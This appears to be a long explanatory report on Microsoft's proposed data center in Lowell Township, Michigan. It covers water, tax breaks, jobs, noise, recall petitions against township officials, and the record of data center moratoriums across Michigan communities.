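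The data center would use an estimated 30,000 gallons a day, or 2% of the plant's current capacity. The 500,000-gallon limit that the city and township discussed in December is one-third of that capacity. Burns expected the expansion to take at least three years, so an agreement with Microsoft would need a lower limit until the new capacity was ready.

The city says it must spend about $10 million to expand the plant whether or not Microsoft builds. Supervisor Jerry Hale told FOX 17 that a development agreement could pass the cost to the business, but that local ratepayers would have to cover it if the township denied the project. This was one of Hale's main reasons for considering a data center. Greg Forbes, a township resident, praised local leaders for looking for a solution but objected that they had presented residents with "either this or nothing".

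Hale's argument is partly fair, because a large new taxpayer would help pay for a plant the area needs anyway, but the benefit is smaller than it first appears. The city and township said the money would come from the data center's property taxes, and whatever they spend on the plant can't go to other services. Another business in the park could also contribute, though probably less. And a campus that takes ten years to build might not pay much tax by the time the first bills for building the plant arrive.

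Kevin McNamara, Van Buren Township's supervisor, expects Google's campus to lower local water rates by buying a lot of water through a short connection, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Massive data center plans in Van Buren Township move forward, despite pushback*. This wouldn't help Lowell much, because a customer that uses 30,000 gallons a day pays little in water bills, though it also puts little strain on the system.

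Lowell Township can write a daily water limit into its ordinance or the rezoning agreement. The city controls the water service and can set its own conditions or refuse to expand the system for the project. In April, Ypsilanti Township asked the regional water utility to impose its own moratorium, Planet Detroit reported. The state regulates large withdrawals directly from the ground, and only lawmakers could impose a statewide limit for data centers.

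### The state tax exemption

Michigan exempts qualifying data centers from its 6% sales and use tax. To qualify, an operator must invest at least $250 million and create at least 30 jobs that pay 150% of the local median wage. Bridge Michigan reports that the operator must also get 90% of its electricity from clean sources within six years. The Michigan Strategic Fund, a state economic development body, certifies each project and must revoke the certificate if the site stops qualifying.

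For a $1 billion campus, the exemption could be worth up to $60 million. The actual figure would be lower because land and some other costs aren't subject to sales tax. But data centers replace their servers regularly, and the exemption could also apply to later purchases.

The Senate Fiscal Agency expected the exemptions to cost at least $90 million statewide through 2050, according to Bridge Michigan, although Michigan Public's *As data centers expand in Michigan, so do environmental and economic concerns* gives 2065 as the end date. That estimate looks low because the Saline campus alone, which is expected to cost $16 billion, could save up to $960 million if every dollar qualified. Even a tenth of that saving would exceed the statewide minimum.

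Without the exemption, the state might not have collected all of this money, because some companies would have built elsewhere. Steve DelBianco, who heads the tech industry group NetChoice, told Bridge Michigan that the group's members locate only in states with this kind of exemption. If that is true, the exemption costs Michigan less than the full amount, and repealing it could stop projects without any township having to refuse them.

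In September, Sen. Jim Runestad, a sponsor of the proposed statewide moratorium, was planning a bill to repeal Michigan's data center tax breaks, according to *Michigan Data Center Tax Breaks Could Be Repealed Under New State Legislation* (Ford, 2026). He argued that taxpayers deserved more transparency and that corporations should not get special treatment. The repeal is not known to have become law by December 5.

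### Property tax in Lowell

The township and the city say the data center could generate "millions" in property tax. They have not published a detailed calculation, but the claim is plausible. Michigan assesses property at half its market value, so $1 billion of taxable buildings and equipment would initially be assessed at $500 million. Each mill of tax ($1 per $1,000 of assessed value) would raise $500,000 in the first year, so ten mills would raise $5 million.

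Revenue would probably not stay at that level. Servers lose value quickly, so the tax on them falls unless the company keeps replacing them. The total also includes money for other governments and schools, and neither the city nor the township has published a forecast of its own share.

WHMI's *Trustee* reports a much larger estimate from Bob Wilson, a Howell Township trustee, who said a data center proposed there could add $20 million or more a year to the township's budget. He had just toured an Ohio data center on a trip sponsored by DTE. His estimate is for a different project, so it shouldn't be used to predict Lowell's revenue.

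Microsoft's commitment not to seek tax abatements would protect local revenue. Saline Township had to bargain over a tax break after construction began. The developers there asked for a $147 million local tax break in 2026, and the township approved one about a ninth as large, according to Gardner's *Massive data center wins local tax break* (2026).

Lowell could gain from a data center even if Michigan as a whole did not, because the township and city would benefit from the property tax while the state gave up the sales tax. Local officials can refuse a property tax abatement, but only state lawmakers can repeal the sales tax exemption.

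### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

The December 2025 estimates were for up to 2,000 construction jobs and 250 to 400 permanent ones. The construction figure may describe only the busiest period. Those jobs would end when construction finished, although a ten-year project could employ some workers for years.

Lowell's estimate of permanent jobs looks high. Michigan Public, citing Planet Detroit, reports that most data centers employ 10 to 100 people. The developers in Saline expect to hire 450 for a $16 billion campus, or about 28 for every $1 billion. Lowell's estimate is 9 to 14 times that rate if its campus costs $1 billion.

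One possible explanation is that five separate buildings need more staff than one. The $1 billion may also leave out the servers, and the estimate may count security guards and maintenance workers employed by contractors, which Microsoft lists among the usual data center roles. But Consumers' own witness told the commission that data centers provide few permanent jobs for their size.

The state's cost per job depends heavily on how many people a data center employs. If a $1 billion campus received the full $60 million in sales tax relief and employed 250 to 400 people, the state would give up $150,000 to $240,000 per job. With only the required 30 jobs, it would give up $2 million per job, which is also the national average for subsidized data center jobs, according to one expert cited by Planet Detroit.

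At the January board meeting, one resident asked why the township couldn't attract shops or manufacturing that would employ local people. A factory on the same land might well employ more people than a data center. But the park had been empty for years, so if the township turned down Microsoft, it might wait a long time for a factory.

Lowell can ask Microsoft for a hiring estimate and weigh it before voting on the rezoning, but it has limited power to demand jobs through zoning. The state can set and enforce job requirements through the tax exemption, though its requirement of 30 jobs is low for a campus of five buildings.

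### Noise and farmland

A data center's cooling fans may bother neighbors more than its backup generators, because the fans can run day and night while the generators run during power failures and tests. This noise is another disadvantage of air-cooled chillers, which save water but need large outdoor fans.

Microsoft has not published expected noise levels for Lowell. Saline's limit of 55 decibels allows ten times as much sound energy as the 45-decibel limit in Williamstown's draft, and most people hear a sound at 55 decibels as roughly twice as loud as one at 45.

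Neighbors of Google's site in Van Buren were already complaining about construction noise and dust when the planning commission approved the final plan in October, House reported.

Developers often choose farmland because it is cheap and already cleared, and they look for fields near high-voltage lines. In Howell Township, developers offered to leave at least 500 acres undeveloped, use no local water for cooling and accept a stricter noise standard. The planning commission still rejected the farmland rezoning, according to ClickOnDetroit (2025). A community may not want to convert the land even when developers offer good conditions.

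The farmland objection is weaker in Lowell because Covenant Business Park already has industrial zoning. The petition correctly cites the township master plan's goal of preserving productive farmland, but turning down Microsoft would not protect this site from other development unless the board also changed the zoning or found a way to preserve the land.

Townships have more control over noise and land use than over the other effects. Lowell can set decibel limits, require sound surveys and restrict generator testing to certain hours. It can also set a minimum distance between the buildings and homes. The state environmental department regulates the generators' exhaust.

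## What happened in Lowell Township after the vote?

As of December 5, 2026, Lowell Township is not known to have approved or refused Microsoft's rezoning request. Its advisory committee has drafted a data center ordinance, which still needs a public hearing and a board vote. Three residents have filed to run against township board members in 2027, almost certainly in a recall election on May 4.

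### The June 8 meeting

Hundreds of people came to the planning commission's meeting on June 8. It lasted nearly six and a half hours, FOX 17 reported. Microsoft's presentation took almost an hour and public comment took about three. Microsoft had decided not to take questions from the public that night, according to WOOD Radio.

Company representatives told the commission that the campus would not increase electricity costs for nearby residents. That claim goes further than Microsoft's binding commitment to pay a "fair share", and the company can't guarantee it because state regulators decide how to divide the costs. Nicole Ronda, a township resident who distrusted the assurances about water, told FOX 17 that data center companies were coming to Michigan because "they want our water, despite what they say".

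Ryan Bennett, the business manager of a plumbers and pipefitters union, said it was helpful that Microsoft had become more transparent. Bennett, who lives in Twin Lake, not Lowell, wanted local workers to get the construction jobs if the community decided it wanted the campus, but he did not urge the township to approve the project.

The commission ended the night without a decision. It planned a workshop with Microsoft on June 22, a regular meeting on July 13 that Microsoft would also attend, and a workshop with Consumers Energy on July 27. As of June 16, the township had not announced a time or place for the first workshop, according to FOX 17. There is no known account of whether the three sessions took place as planned. The July 27 workshop could have been especially useful because Consumers could say how much power the campus would need.

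### Where the application stands

The application was probably still undecided in December. In November, FOX 17 still described the data center as proposed. Board approval would have been hard to miss, since it would have given a well-organized opposition 30 days to petition for a referendum. A suspension like the one Franklin Partners requested in December 2025 would be easier to miss.

A long wait doesn't necessarily mean the commission opposes the project. In Gaines Township, where Microsoft is also seeking a rezoning, a committee put off its decision after hundreds of people protested, FOX 17 reported. If Lowell's commission has also put off its decision, Microsoft's request has waited about as long as it would have under the rejected six-month moratorium, though the township could have acted on it at any time.

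### The draft ordinance

The draft Meyer described in November is nearly 30 pages long, but no known account details its limits on setbacks, noise, water and power, or any rules for decommissioning (dismantling a data center after it closes).

The length of the committee's draft suggests that it does much more than Microsoft's proposed text amendment, which would add data centers to the permitted uses in the Light Industrial district. The board could adopt the draft and reject Microsoft's amendment, or combine the two by permitting data centers in that district only if they meet the committee's standards.

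The ordinance would most likely cover Microsoft's project if it took effect before the company submitted a site plan, and Microsoft is not known to have submitted one. Microsoft could also settle whether the ordinance applies by adding compliance with it to the binding commitments in its rezoning request.

The draft is not yet binding. As a zoning amendment, it would still have to go through the planning commission and the board, which could easily take until 2027. Voters could also challenge the ordinance through a referendum, but if opponents of the data center blocked an ordinance they considered too weak, they could leave the township with no data center standards while Microsoft's request was still pending.

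### How a recall works in Michigan

WGVU reported that people in the audience shouted for a recall on the night of the May vote. They could not seek a referendum because the board had not changed the zoning, but they could try to recall the board members.

Michigan's procedure has five main steps, according to the Michigan Bureau of Elections' *Election Officials Manual* (2026):

1. **Wording.** A registered voter in the official's district writes the reasons for the recall and submits them to the county election commission. The commission meets 10 to 20 days later and decides whether each reason is factual and clear. It must reject the petition if even one reason fails. It doesn't consider whether the reasons are good ones.
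2. **Appeal.** The official or the sponsor has 10 days to appeal to the circuit court. An appeal stops organizers from collecting signatures until the court approves the wording or 40 days pass, whichever comes first.
3. **Signatures.** Organizers need signatures equal to 25% of the votes for governor in the official's district at the last election for that office. They can use the approved wording for 180 days, but a signature counts only if the voter signed within 60 days before the petition was filed.
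4. **Checking.** The county clerk checks the forms and the signers' voter registration, and the official can challenge signatures. The clerk has 35 days from the filing to make a final decision.
5. **Election.** The recall goes on the first regular May or November ballot at least 95 days after the filing. The official runs against any challengers, and whoever gets the most votes serves the rest of the term.

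A recall petition can name only one official, so removing three board members takes three petitions and three sets of signatures. Organizers can't add signatures after filing a petition, because the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Election Law* (1954) treats the first filing as the total filing. They can't file signatures in the first or last year of a four-year term. If the official wins the recall election, nobody can file another recall petition against them for the rest of the term.

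Voters don't get a separate question on whether to remove the official. This can help an unpopular incumbent who faces several opponents. An official with 40% of the vote would keep the seat if two challengers split the other 60% evenly.

### The petitions against three Lowell officials

On June 16 the Kent County commission unanimously approved all seven petitions from a group called Lowell Township Recall, FOX 17 reported. Three were against Supervisor Jerry Hale, and two each were against trustees Mark Anderson and William Thompson. The group accused all three of ignoring residents' concerns and putting Microsoft's interests first. Its co-chair, Jennifer Stewart Dodgson, said the wording "was clear and it was factual", and the commission's approval meant only that it agreed with her on those two points.

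The group may have submitted several petitions for each official in case the commission rejected one version. Organizers could then circulate whichever version they preferred.

An online petition by Jessica S had called for the recall of all five members who voted against the moratorium. Lowell Township Recall left out two of them, Carlton Blough and Andy Vander Ziel, and is not known to have explained why. Both had publicly supported a committee to draft rules, so they may have seemed less hostile to residents' concerns. Leaving them out also meant the group had fewer signatures to collect.

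The group needed to replace only two of the five to change the board's majority. Monica Burtt and Ronda Benedict had voted for the moratorium, so if two of the three targeted officials lost to challengers who also supported it, supporters would have four of the seven votes. Replacing all three would give them five.

The number of signatures that organizers filed is not known, but they probably needed fewer than 1,100 for each official. A petition filed before November 3, 2026 would have needed signatures equal to a quarter of the township's 2022 vote for governor. Lowell voters cast 4,382 ballots in the November 2024 presidential election, according to Kent County's *Jerry Hale (R)*, and a quarter of that is about 1,096. The 2022 vote was probably smaller, because turnout is usually lower when Michigan elects a governor.

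The group aimed to finish by July 31, 95 days before the November election. That gave it only five weeks after the appeal period ended. The Lowell recall did not reach the November ballot.

### Is the 2027 election a recall?

On November 10, three residents filed to challenge the current board (Meyer, 2026, *3 Lowell neighbors file to challenge township board incumbents in 2027 election*). They said they were concerned about the proposed data center and wanted greater transparency. They appear to be running in a recall election.

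Hale won a four-year term in November 2024, so the next regular election for supervisor is in 2028. The three residents are running against incumbents, so the election isn't to fill an empty seat. The number of challengers also matches the number of officials targeted in June.

The November 10 filing date is also consistent with a recall. Challengers in a recall have 10 days to file after the county clerk calls the election, so the clerk would have called this one on or after October 31. Since the clerk has at most 35 days to review a petition, organizers would have filed theirs no earlier than September 26. That was too late for the November ballot but early enough for May 4, 2027. *Efforts to Recall Dorr Twp. Supervisor Over Microsoft Data Center Stifled* (Stevens, 2026) also gives May 4 as the next possible recall date after November.

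The county's formal call for the recall election would confirm the date and which incumbents are on the ballot. They will probably be Hale, Anderson and Thompson, although an official can withdraw within 10 days of the petition's filing.

A Republican who wanted to challenge Hale in the recall would have to run without a party label unless Hale withdrew. Township offices are partisan, but a recall has no primary. The incumbent automatically gets the nomination of the party that nominated them at the last election, according to the Michigan Bureau of Elections.

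Hale ran unopposed for the seat in both the primary and the general election in 2024, receiving 3,045 votes while 1,337 voters left the race blank, according to Kent County records. People often skip uncontested races, so the blank votes are little evidence of how much support Hale had. The election also took place before the public knew about the data center.

Officials facing a recall keep their powers until the result is certified, so the current board could vote on both the ordinance and the rezoning before May 4. If it approved the rezoning, a new majority could try to change the zoning back, but Microsoft or the landowner might sue. A referendum would be a more direct way to stop the rezoning. If the board waited until after the election, the recall results could determine who votes on Microsoft's request.

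### Why most data center recalls stalled

Bridge Michigan counted at least 28 officials in eight Michigan communities who faced recall efforts over data centers. Apparently only one of them, Mason councilmember Elaine Ferris, reached the November 2026 ballot. Bridge Michigan published its tally before the election, so it does not include the result.

| Community | Officials targeted | What happened |
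|---|---|---|
| Lowell Township | Supervisor and two trustees | Missed the November ballot; election likely on May 4, 2027 |
| City of Mason | Mayor and a councilmember | Clerk rejected the petitions against the mayor; councilmember reached the November ballot |
| Dorr Township | Supervisor | County commission had rejected the wording twice by June |
| Lyon Township | All seven board members | County commission approved the wording, but the effort missed the November ballot |
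| Saline Township | Supervisor and other board members | Recall effort failed |
| Augusta Township | All board members | Missed the November ballot |

In Dorr Township, where Microsoft owns land, residents' recall effort failed at the first step. Stevens reported that Allegan County's clerk, Bob Genetski, said a recall petition had to rely on facts, not opinions. The report also says organizers would need around 5,000 signatures by September 3 to reach the November ballot, but both figures look wrong. If 5,000 signatures were 25% of the votes cast for governor, Dorr would have cast 20,000 votes, which is more than its population. The 95-day rule put the deadline at July 31.

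In Mason, south of Lansing, a small mistake forced organizers of a recall campaign to start again after they had collected the signatures. Ingham County Clerk Barb Byrum rejected the petitions against Mayor Russell Whipple because their wording differed from the approved text, according to WKAR's *Recall effort continues against city of Mason mayor*. The organizers then aimed for May 2027. Campaigner Paula Caltrider said they had kept copies of everyone's signatures. The copies could help them find supporters, who would have to sign again.

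Lyon Township's recall petitions did not mention the data center. They cited a January vote to raise pay, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Residents fight back* (2026). A pay vote is easier to prove than an accusation that officials ignored the public, which might not pass a factual review. But citing the raise also let trustees call the campaign misleading. Trustee Kristofer Enlow said the raise was a cost-of-living increase for all township employees, according to Mathews's *Oakland County Election Commission Approves Recall Petition Language For Lyon Township Board* (2026).

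Lyon's board had not voted on the project either. The planning commission gave it conditional approval because the zoning ordinance already permitted data centers on the site. Trustee Lise Blades said the board had no legal authority to overturn the decision and that trying could cost residents millions of dollars. Craig Kreutzberg, a spokesperson for the opponents, hoped the threat of a recall would push the board to look for grounds to retract the approval. Lowell's recall is more clearly connected to the dispute, because the three officials voted on the moratorium and their board will decide the rezoning.

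In Augusta Township, residents pursued a recall and a referendum at the same time. Planet Detroit (2026) reported that organizers needed 934 signatures for each board member by July 31, and that the rezoning was on the August 4 ballot. The supervisor called the recall organizers "jackasses" and "low lives" online.

Recalls are more likely to succeed once they reach voters. According to Ellis (2026), 34 officials nationwide faced recall votes over all kinds of issues in the first half of 2026, and 79% of them lost their seats. Only 8% of all officials targeted in that period were removed. Those figures don't predict what will happen in Lowell, because states have different rules and a campaign strong enough to reach the ballot may already have wide support. Ballotpedia (2026) found that Michigan had 108 of the 329 officials targeted, more than any other state, although many of those efforts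 had nothing to do with data centers.

In Saline Township, anger over a data center went well beyond recall petitions. Treasurer Jennifer Zink resigned in May 2026, citing death threats over the project, Planet Detroit (2026) reported. Zink had publicly defended the board's original refusal of the data center. Supervisor Tom Hammond survived a recall effort over the settlement and told Bridge Michigan that it had not felt personal. Hammond thought the dispute had increased civic engagement, with dozens of people at some meetings that used to draw a handful.

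Sarah Mills of the University of Michigan warned that recalls could remove experienced officials and discourage residents from serving on local boards. She also attributed some of the anger to the fact that Michigan usually brings residents into the process after a developer has designed a project and applied, when residents have less chance to change it.

Officials who write rules early can still face a recall. Ferris, who had served on Mason's council for 18 years, said the vote that led to the recall was meant to protect the city by adopting regulations before a developer arrived.

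## How many Michigan communities have paused data centers, and what came of it?

At least 56 Michigan communities had adopted data center moratoriums by December 5, 2026, and the real number is probably much higher. Many of these moratoriums have already reached the end of their first term. Their effect on developers is hard to judge because communities often adopt a moratorium when residents are already fighting a project.

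### MLive's tally

In late April 2026, three weeks before the votes in Lowell and Meridian, the news organization MLive counted 51 cities and townships with moratoriums. Together they covered 1,466 square miles, an area about the size of Rhode Island, according to Macomb Daily's *As data center moratoriums stack up, some 1,500 square miles in Michigan* (2026). The pauses ranged from 90 days to two years. MLive mentioned Lowell only as a township considering a moratorium.

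The 51 communities on the list covered 2.5% of the state's land, an average of 28.7 square miles each. Surveyors laid out most Michigan townships at about 36 square miles, so small cities probably bring the average down. Sarah Mills of the University of Michigan told MLive that more than 1,300 Michigan jurisdictions have zoning power, so the 51 were less than 4% of the governments that could have adopted a pause.

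By late May, WKAR, citing MLive, put the total at "over 1,500 square miles". Two more communities of average size would have been enough to pass 1,500.

These figures are a poor measure of how much construction the moratoriums prevent, because a data center needs only a small part of the land. Saline Township's 575-acre campus covers less than one square mile, and Covenant Business Park in Lowell just over a third of a square mile. Developers couldn't use much of the other land in a township because it has homes on it or lies far from a high-voltage line. The Mining Journal reported that Green Lake, Stronach and Hayes townships in the northwestern Lower Peninsula adopted pauses although nobody had publicly proposed a data center in the region.

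But 2.5% of the land could contain a much larger share of the good data center sites. Hayes Township, for example, was worried about the former Big Rock Point nuclear plant, and an old power plant site may still have a useful grid connection. No known analysis has compared MLive's list with maps of transmission lines, substations and industrial zoning, which would be needed to show what the moratoriums put off limits.

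The list is also uneven. Washtenaw County had 14 of the moratoriums, and most of them followed the approval of the Saline Township campus.

### Why other counts differ

In February, Bridge Michigan counted 19 communities that had passed or proposed data center moratoriums. Later that month, WKAR (2026) counted at least 27 with active moratoriums.

In September, French (2026) wrote in *Survey*, an article for Bridge Michigan, that at least 18 local governments had adopted or proposed pauses. That number was far too low by then and probably comes from the February article, which counted Howell Township and at least 18 others.

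An open dataset, *Michigan Moratoria* (2026), lists 34 entries as of late April, fewer than MLive found at the same time. It includes an indefinite moratorium by the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians and a 12-month halt on water service by the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority. MLive counted only cities and townships, so neither would be on its list. The dataset also includes proposals that no board had adopted, including Lowell's, and one row for "other" moratoriums that doesn't name a community.

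The dataset's labels are unreliable. Its summary lists four entries as pending, but its table lists 15, and the detailed notes describe several of those as active. Manchester Township, for instance, is labeled pending even though its ordinance dates from October 2025. In *Moratorium Nation*, the working paper behind the dataset, Bommarito (2026) warns that communities were adopting, extending and replacing moratoriums almost every week.

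The newest published total is from Michigan Public, which counted at least 52 communities in late June. That was slightly low, because Meridian and Lyon townships both adopted moratoriums in May, and adding them to MLive's count of 51 gives 53. Lansing followed in July and Garfield Township in August. In November the Alpena Township board approved a one-year pause, according to The Alpena News' *Alpena Township approves one-year data center moratorium* (2026). These three bring the total to 56, not counting any others that MLive missed.

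### A survey suggests there are hundreds

The University of Michigan's Center for Local, State, and Urban Policy (CLOSUP) surveyed local officials from March 30 to June 9 and got responses from 72% of the state's jurisdictions, according to its *Spring 2026 Michigan Public Policy Survey* (2026). French puts the number of responding jurisdictions at 1,328. CLOSUP's *Does jurisdiction have a moratorium* shows that 39% reported a current moratorium on large-scale data centers and another 33% were considering one.

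CLOSUP's table doesn't show how many jurisdictions answered that question. In its questionnaire, *Michigan Public Policy Survey (MPPS) Local Government Fiscal Tracking Survey* (2026), CLOSUP told jurisdictions that don't plan or zone to skip it. If only half of the 1,328 answered, 39% would still be about 260 moratoriums, five times MLive's count. The survey could match Michigan Public's 52 only if about 133 jurisdictions had answered.

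The survey is probably closer to the truth. Officials usually know whether their own board has adopted a moratorium, and a small township can adopt one without any reporter noticing. Some officials may have counted informal pauses, which would make the percentage too high, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

| Source | Period in 2026 | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Michigan | February | 19 | Moratoriums passed or proposed |
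| WKAR | Late February | 27 | Active moratoriums |
| MLive | Late April | 51 | Cities and townships that had passed one |
| *Michigan Moratoria* | Late April | 34 | Passed, proposed and past moratoriums, including a tribe's and a utility authority's |
| Michigan Public | Late June | 52 | Communities that had enacted one |
| CLOSUP | March 30 to June 9 | 39% | Responding jurisdictions that plan or zone |

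In the survey, 74% of urban jurisdictions had a moratorium, compared with 32% of rural ones. The share was 64% in the southeast of the state and 11% in the northern Lower Peninsula. Yet French reports that only 12% of rural officials believe the benefits of data centers outweigh the costs, compared with 40% of urban officials. Rural boards may simply have been slower to act, since 43% were considering a moratorium at the time.

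Like Meridian, most communities that paused data centers had probably not heard from a developer. Only 7% of jurisdictions, or about 93 of the 1,328, had been contacted about a possible site, according to CLOSUP's *Jurisdiction has been approached regarding the potential siting*. If there were 260 moratoriums, at least 167 would be in places that no developer had contacted.

Outdated zoning is a good reason to pause early. Michael Homier, an attorney who advises local governments, told MLive that many zoning ordinances are 20 or more years old and were not written for buildings of two million square feet. Mills pointed to rules that allow data centers in office districts because their drafters had small ones in mind. She thought a moratorium could make a lot of sense in those cases.

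But a pause is useful only if the community uses it to work on its rules. About 25% of jurisdictions were drafting data center ordinances, according to CLOSUP's *Jurisdiction is developing ordinances regarding large-scale data centers*, well below the 39% with moratoriums. The two questions went to slightly different groups, and some communities may already have had rules. Even so, a fair number had probably paused before they started writing rules.

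### How many are still in force?

There is no known published count of the moratoriums in force in December, but the dataset gives a rough idea. It lists a start date and a length for 24 entries, 14 of which had reached the end of their first term by December 5. Those communities may have extended their pauses, replaced them with permanent rules or let them lapse.

Hayes Township's 180-day moratorium would have ended around August 9 without an extension. Saginaw's and Pontiac's six-month moratoriums ended in July. East Lansing extended its moratorium.

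A total such as 56 therefore counts communities that have paused data centers at some point. It doesn't show how much of Michigan is closed to data centers now.

### A withdrawal in Howell Township

The best evidence that a moratorium can end a project comes from Howell Township, between Detroit and Lansing. A developer wanted to rezone about 1,000 acres there for a $1 billion campus, reportedly for Meta. The township board adopted a six-month moratorium on November 20, 2025, and the developer withdrew in December.

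The project's backers cited the moratorium as their reason, saying in a statement quoted by Bridge Michigan that "the right thing to do now is to honor the current moratorium" so that the township could develop regulations.

The backers had other reasons to withdraw. The planning commission had rejected the rezoning, and Tim Boal, who sits on both the commission and the township board, told Bridge Michigan that he had never seen such a backlash. A developer that expects to lose a vote may prefer to say it is withdrawing out of respect for a moratorium. The statement also referred to "any future data centers", so the backers did not rule out another proposal.

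Prologis proposed a data center on 312 acres in Washington Township, north of Detroit. The neighboring Village of Romeo responded with a one-year moratorium in January 2026, according to *Michigan Moratoria*. Romeo can't zone land in the township, so its moratorium could only block similar requests within the village and had no legal effect on the Prologis proposal. If Prologis gave up the project, the moratorium probably wouldn't be the reason.

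### Too late for Project Flex

Lyon Township, northwest of Detroit, adopted its 180-day moratorium in May 2026, after its planning commission had conditionally approved Project Flex. The developer, Verrus, plans at least six buildings with 1.8 million square feet of space on 172 acres, according to The Gander's *How many AI data centers are planned in Michigan*. The moratorium covers other large data centers in the township but not Project Flex.

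Craig Kreutzberg, who organizes opposition to Project Flex, told Michigan Public that he was encouraged by the moratorium but frustrated that it wouldn't affect that project. The moratorium could still help if another developer arrived. To affect Project Flex, the township would have needed different rules in place before the developer applied.

Lyon's experience is the clearest evidence for pausing early, since the order of events is enough to explain the result. It applies less directly to Lowell, where Microsoft still needs a rezoning.

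### Communities that tried to write rules

The city council in Mason adopted a 90-day moratorium in January 2026 to create a zoning district for data centers and other technology businesses. It approved the district, and the moratorium ended. Opponents then filed a petition that suspended the new ordinance, and the council voted 4 to 2 to repeal it. As of late April, Mason had no replacement, according to *Michigan Moratoria*.

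The moratorium gave the council enough time to write an ordinance but not to win support for it. Some residents may have seen a new district as an invitation to developers. Mayor Russell Whipple had told Bridge Michigan that data centers could transform the city's revenue and that he didn't see them as "the boogeyman". The dispute later led to the recall campaign against Whipple and a councilmember.

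Williamstown Township has taken longer. It adopted a one-year moratorium in February 2026 and had detailed draft rules by the end of March. On August 26 the planning commission voted 9-0 to postpone the rules to compare them with a model from the Michigan Townships Association, according to draft minutes cited in Baldori Law's *Michigan data center tracker*. Even with an early draft, Williamstown would have needed to extend a six-month moratorium.

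The drafts also differ in how much they would allow. Springfield Township, northwest of Detroit, considered permitting small data centers in some districts and making hyperscale ones a special use in one industrial district. Clark Township, in the Upper Peninsula, reportedly drafted a ban on commercial and hyperscale data centers that would allow only small ones attached to another use. A developer would be more likely to challenge Clark's ban, because state law restricts complete bans.

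Detroit, like Lowell, was writing data center rules without a moratorium, though it had far more staff to do the work. In March the city council voted 6-2 to ask Mayor Mary Sheffield for a two-year pause. Environmental groups were still calling for one in September, while the city was developing regulations, according to Allnutt (2026), in *Environmental groups call for Detroit data center moratorium as city develops ordinance*.

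### Voters decide in Augusta Township

Residents of Augusta Township petitioned to put their board's data center rezoning to a referendum. *Augusta Township voters overturn Data Center rezoning* (Meerschaert, 2026) reports that voters rejected the rezoning by nearly 9 to 1 on August 4, 2026.

In Augusta, the vote itself blocked the rezoning, so there is no doubt about cause and effect. The enormous margin also showed that the people who turned up to object spoke for the rest of the township, which crowded meetings alone can't show.

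Developers remained interested after the vote. On December 4, Allnutt (2026) reported in *Google data center developer eyes Augusta Township for another project* that Panattoni, which is developing Google's campus in Van Buren Township, was exploring a project in Augusta. State environmental regulators had received preliminary site plans that the state linked to Panattoni.

A referendum settles one zoning change but doesn't set standards for the next project. Residents could petition again if Panattoni needs another rezoning, but not if the existing zoning already allows its project. In that case, the township's written rules would matter much more. Augusta could use a moratorium to improve those rules if it acted early enough.

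### Do moratoriums drive developers away?

Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition told MLive that a moratorium signals to companies that a community "might not be the best place" for a multibillion-dollar investment. Marjorie Steele, who leads a group critical of data centers, also saw the early stages of a "chilling effect". Although they agree, both have a reason to believe this, since Tietz wants communities to avoid moratoriums and Steele wants more of them.

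A moratorium could not have caused one of Steele's examples, the withdrawal of a $120 million project in downtown Lansing. The developer, Deep Green, withdrew in April after local opposition, which may have driven it away. WKAR reported the city council's vote for a moratorium in July.

DTE's chief executive took the opposite view in February, saying local moratoriums had "no impact" on the projects the utility might serve. DTE benefits from telling investors its plans are on track, but the claim could also be true because those projects were in places without moratoriums. By late April, only the Saline and Van Buren projects had reached state regulators for approval of their power contracts, so there were few advanced projects for a moratorium to disrupt.

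Steve DelBianco of NetChoice gave Bridge Michigan a simpler explanation: "We look for communities that want us." A moratorium is one sign that a community doesn't want a data center, but so are a hostile planning commission and hundreds of angry residents. These usually occur together, so it is very difficult to separate their effects. A fair test would need similar sites with similar opposition, some with a moratorium and some without.

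Springfield Township adopted its moratorium before anyone had applied to build a data center. Four days later, officials met a developer's representatives about an 84-acre site, according to Government Technology. Officials may already have known about the developer's interest when they voted, so the moratorium may not have been as preemptive as it looks. It also did not immediately end discussions, since the meeting still went ahead.

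### Microsoft in Gaines and Dorr

Microsoft's projects near Grand Rapids come closest to a fair test of what a pause does, because the same company is dealing with several townships at once. It has acquired hundreds of acres in West Michigan and faces separate reviews in Gaines, Dorr and Lowell, according to The Gander.

| Township | Microsoft's position | Local response |
|---|---|---|
| Gaines | Owns land and has asked for a rezoning | A committee put off its decision after protests |
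| Dorr | Owns land | Adopted a moratorium, which Microsoft supported |
| Lowell | Has asked for a rezoning but was not known to own land there as of June | Rejected a moratorium and drafted an ordinance |

Dorr is the best counterexample to the industry's warnings that a moratorium drives developers away, because Microsoft publicly supported the pause there.

Microsoft probably gave up little by supporting the moratorium, though. Grand Valley Lanthorn's *Allendale adopts data center moratorium* described only the Gaines project as officially proposed, and Microsoft is not known to have had an application pending in Dorr. A company that wants a township's approval also has a reason to be polite about its moratorium. A formal application in Dorr after the pause ends, or a decision to sell the land, would be better evidence than Microsoft's support for the moratorium.

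A project can stall without a moratorium. In Gaines, protests led the committee to wait, with no fixed end date. For a developer, a six-month pause that leads to clear rules could be easier to plan around than that kind of delay.

Dorr's experience may also be less useful to other townships because Microsoft has bought land there. A company that already owns a site loses more by leaving than one that is still looking. The Howell developer wanted to rezone about 1,000 acres despite strong opposition, and it left within weeks. There are too few cases to tell whether the difference came from the land, the company, the residents or the moratorium.
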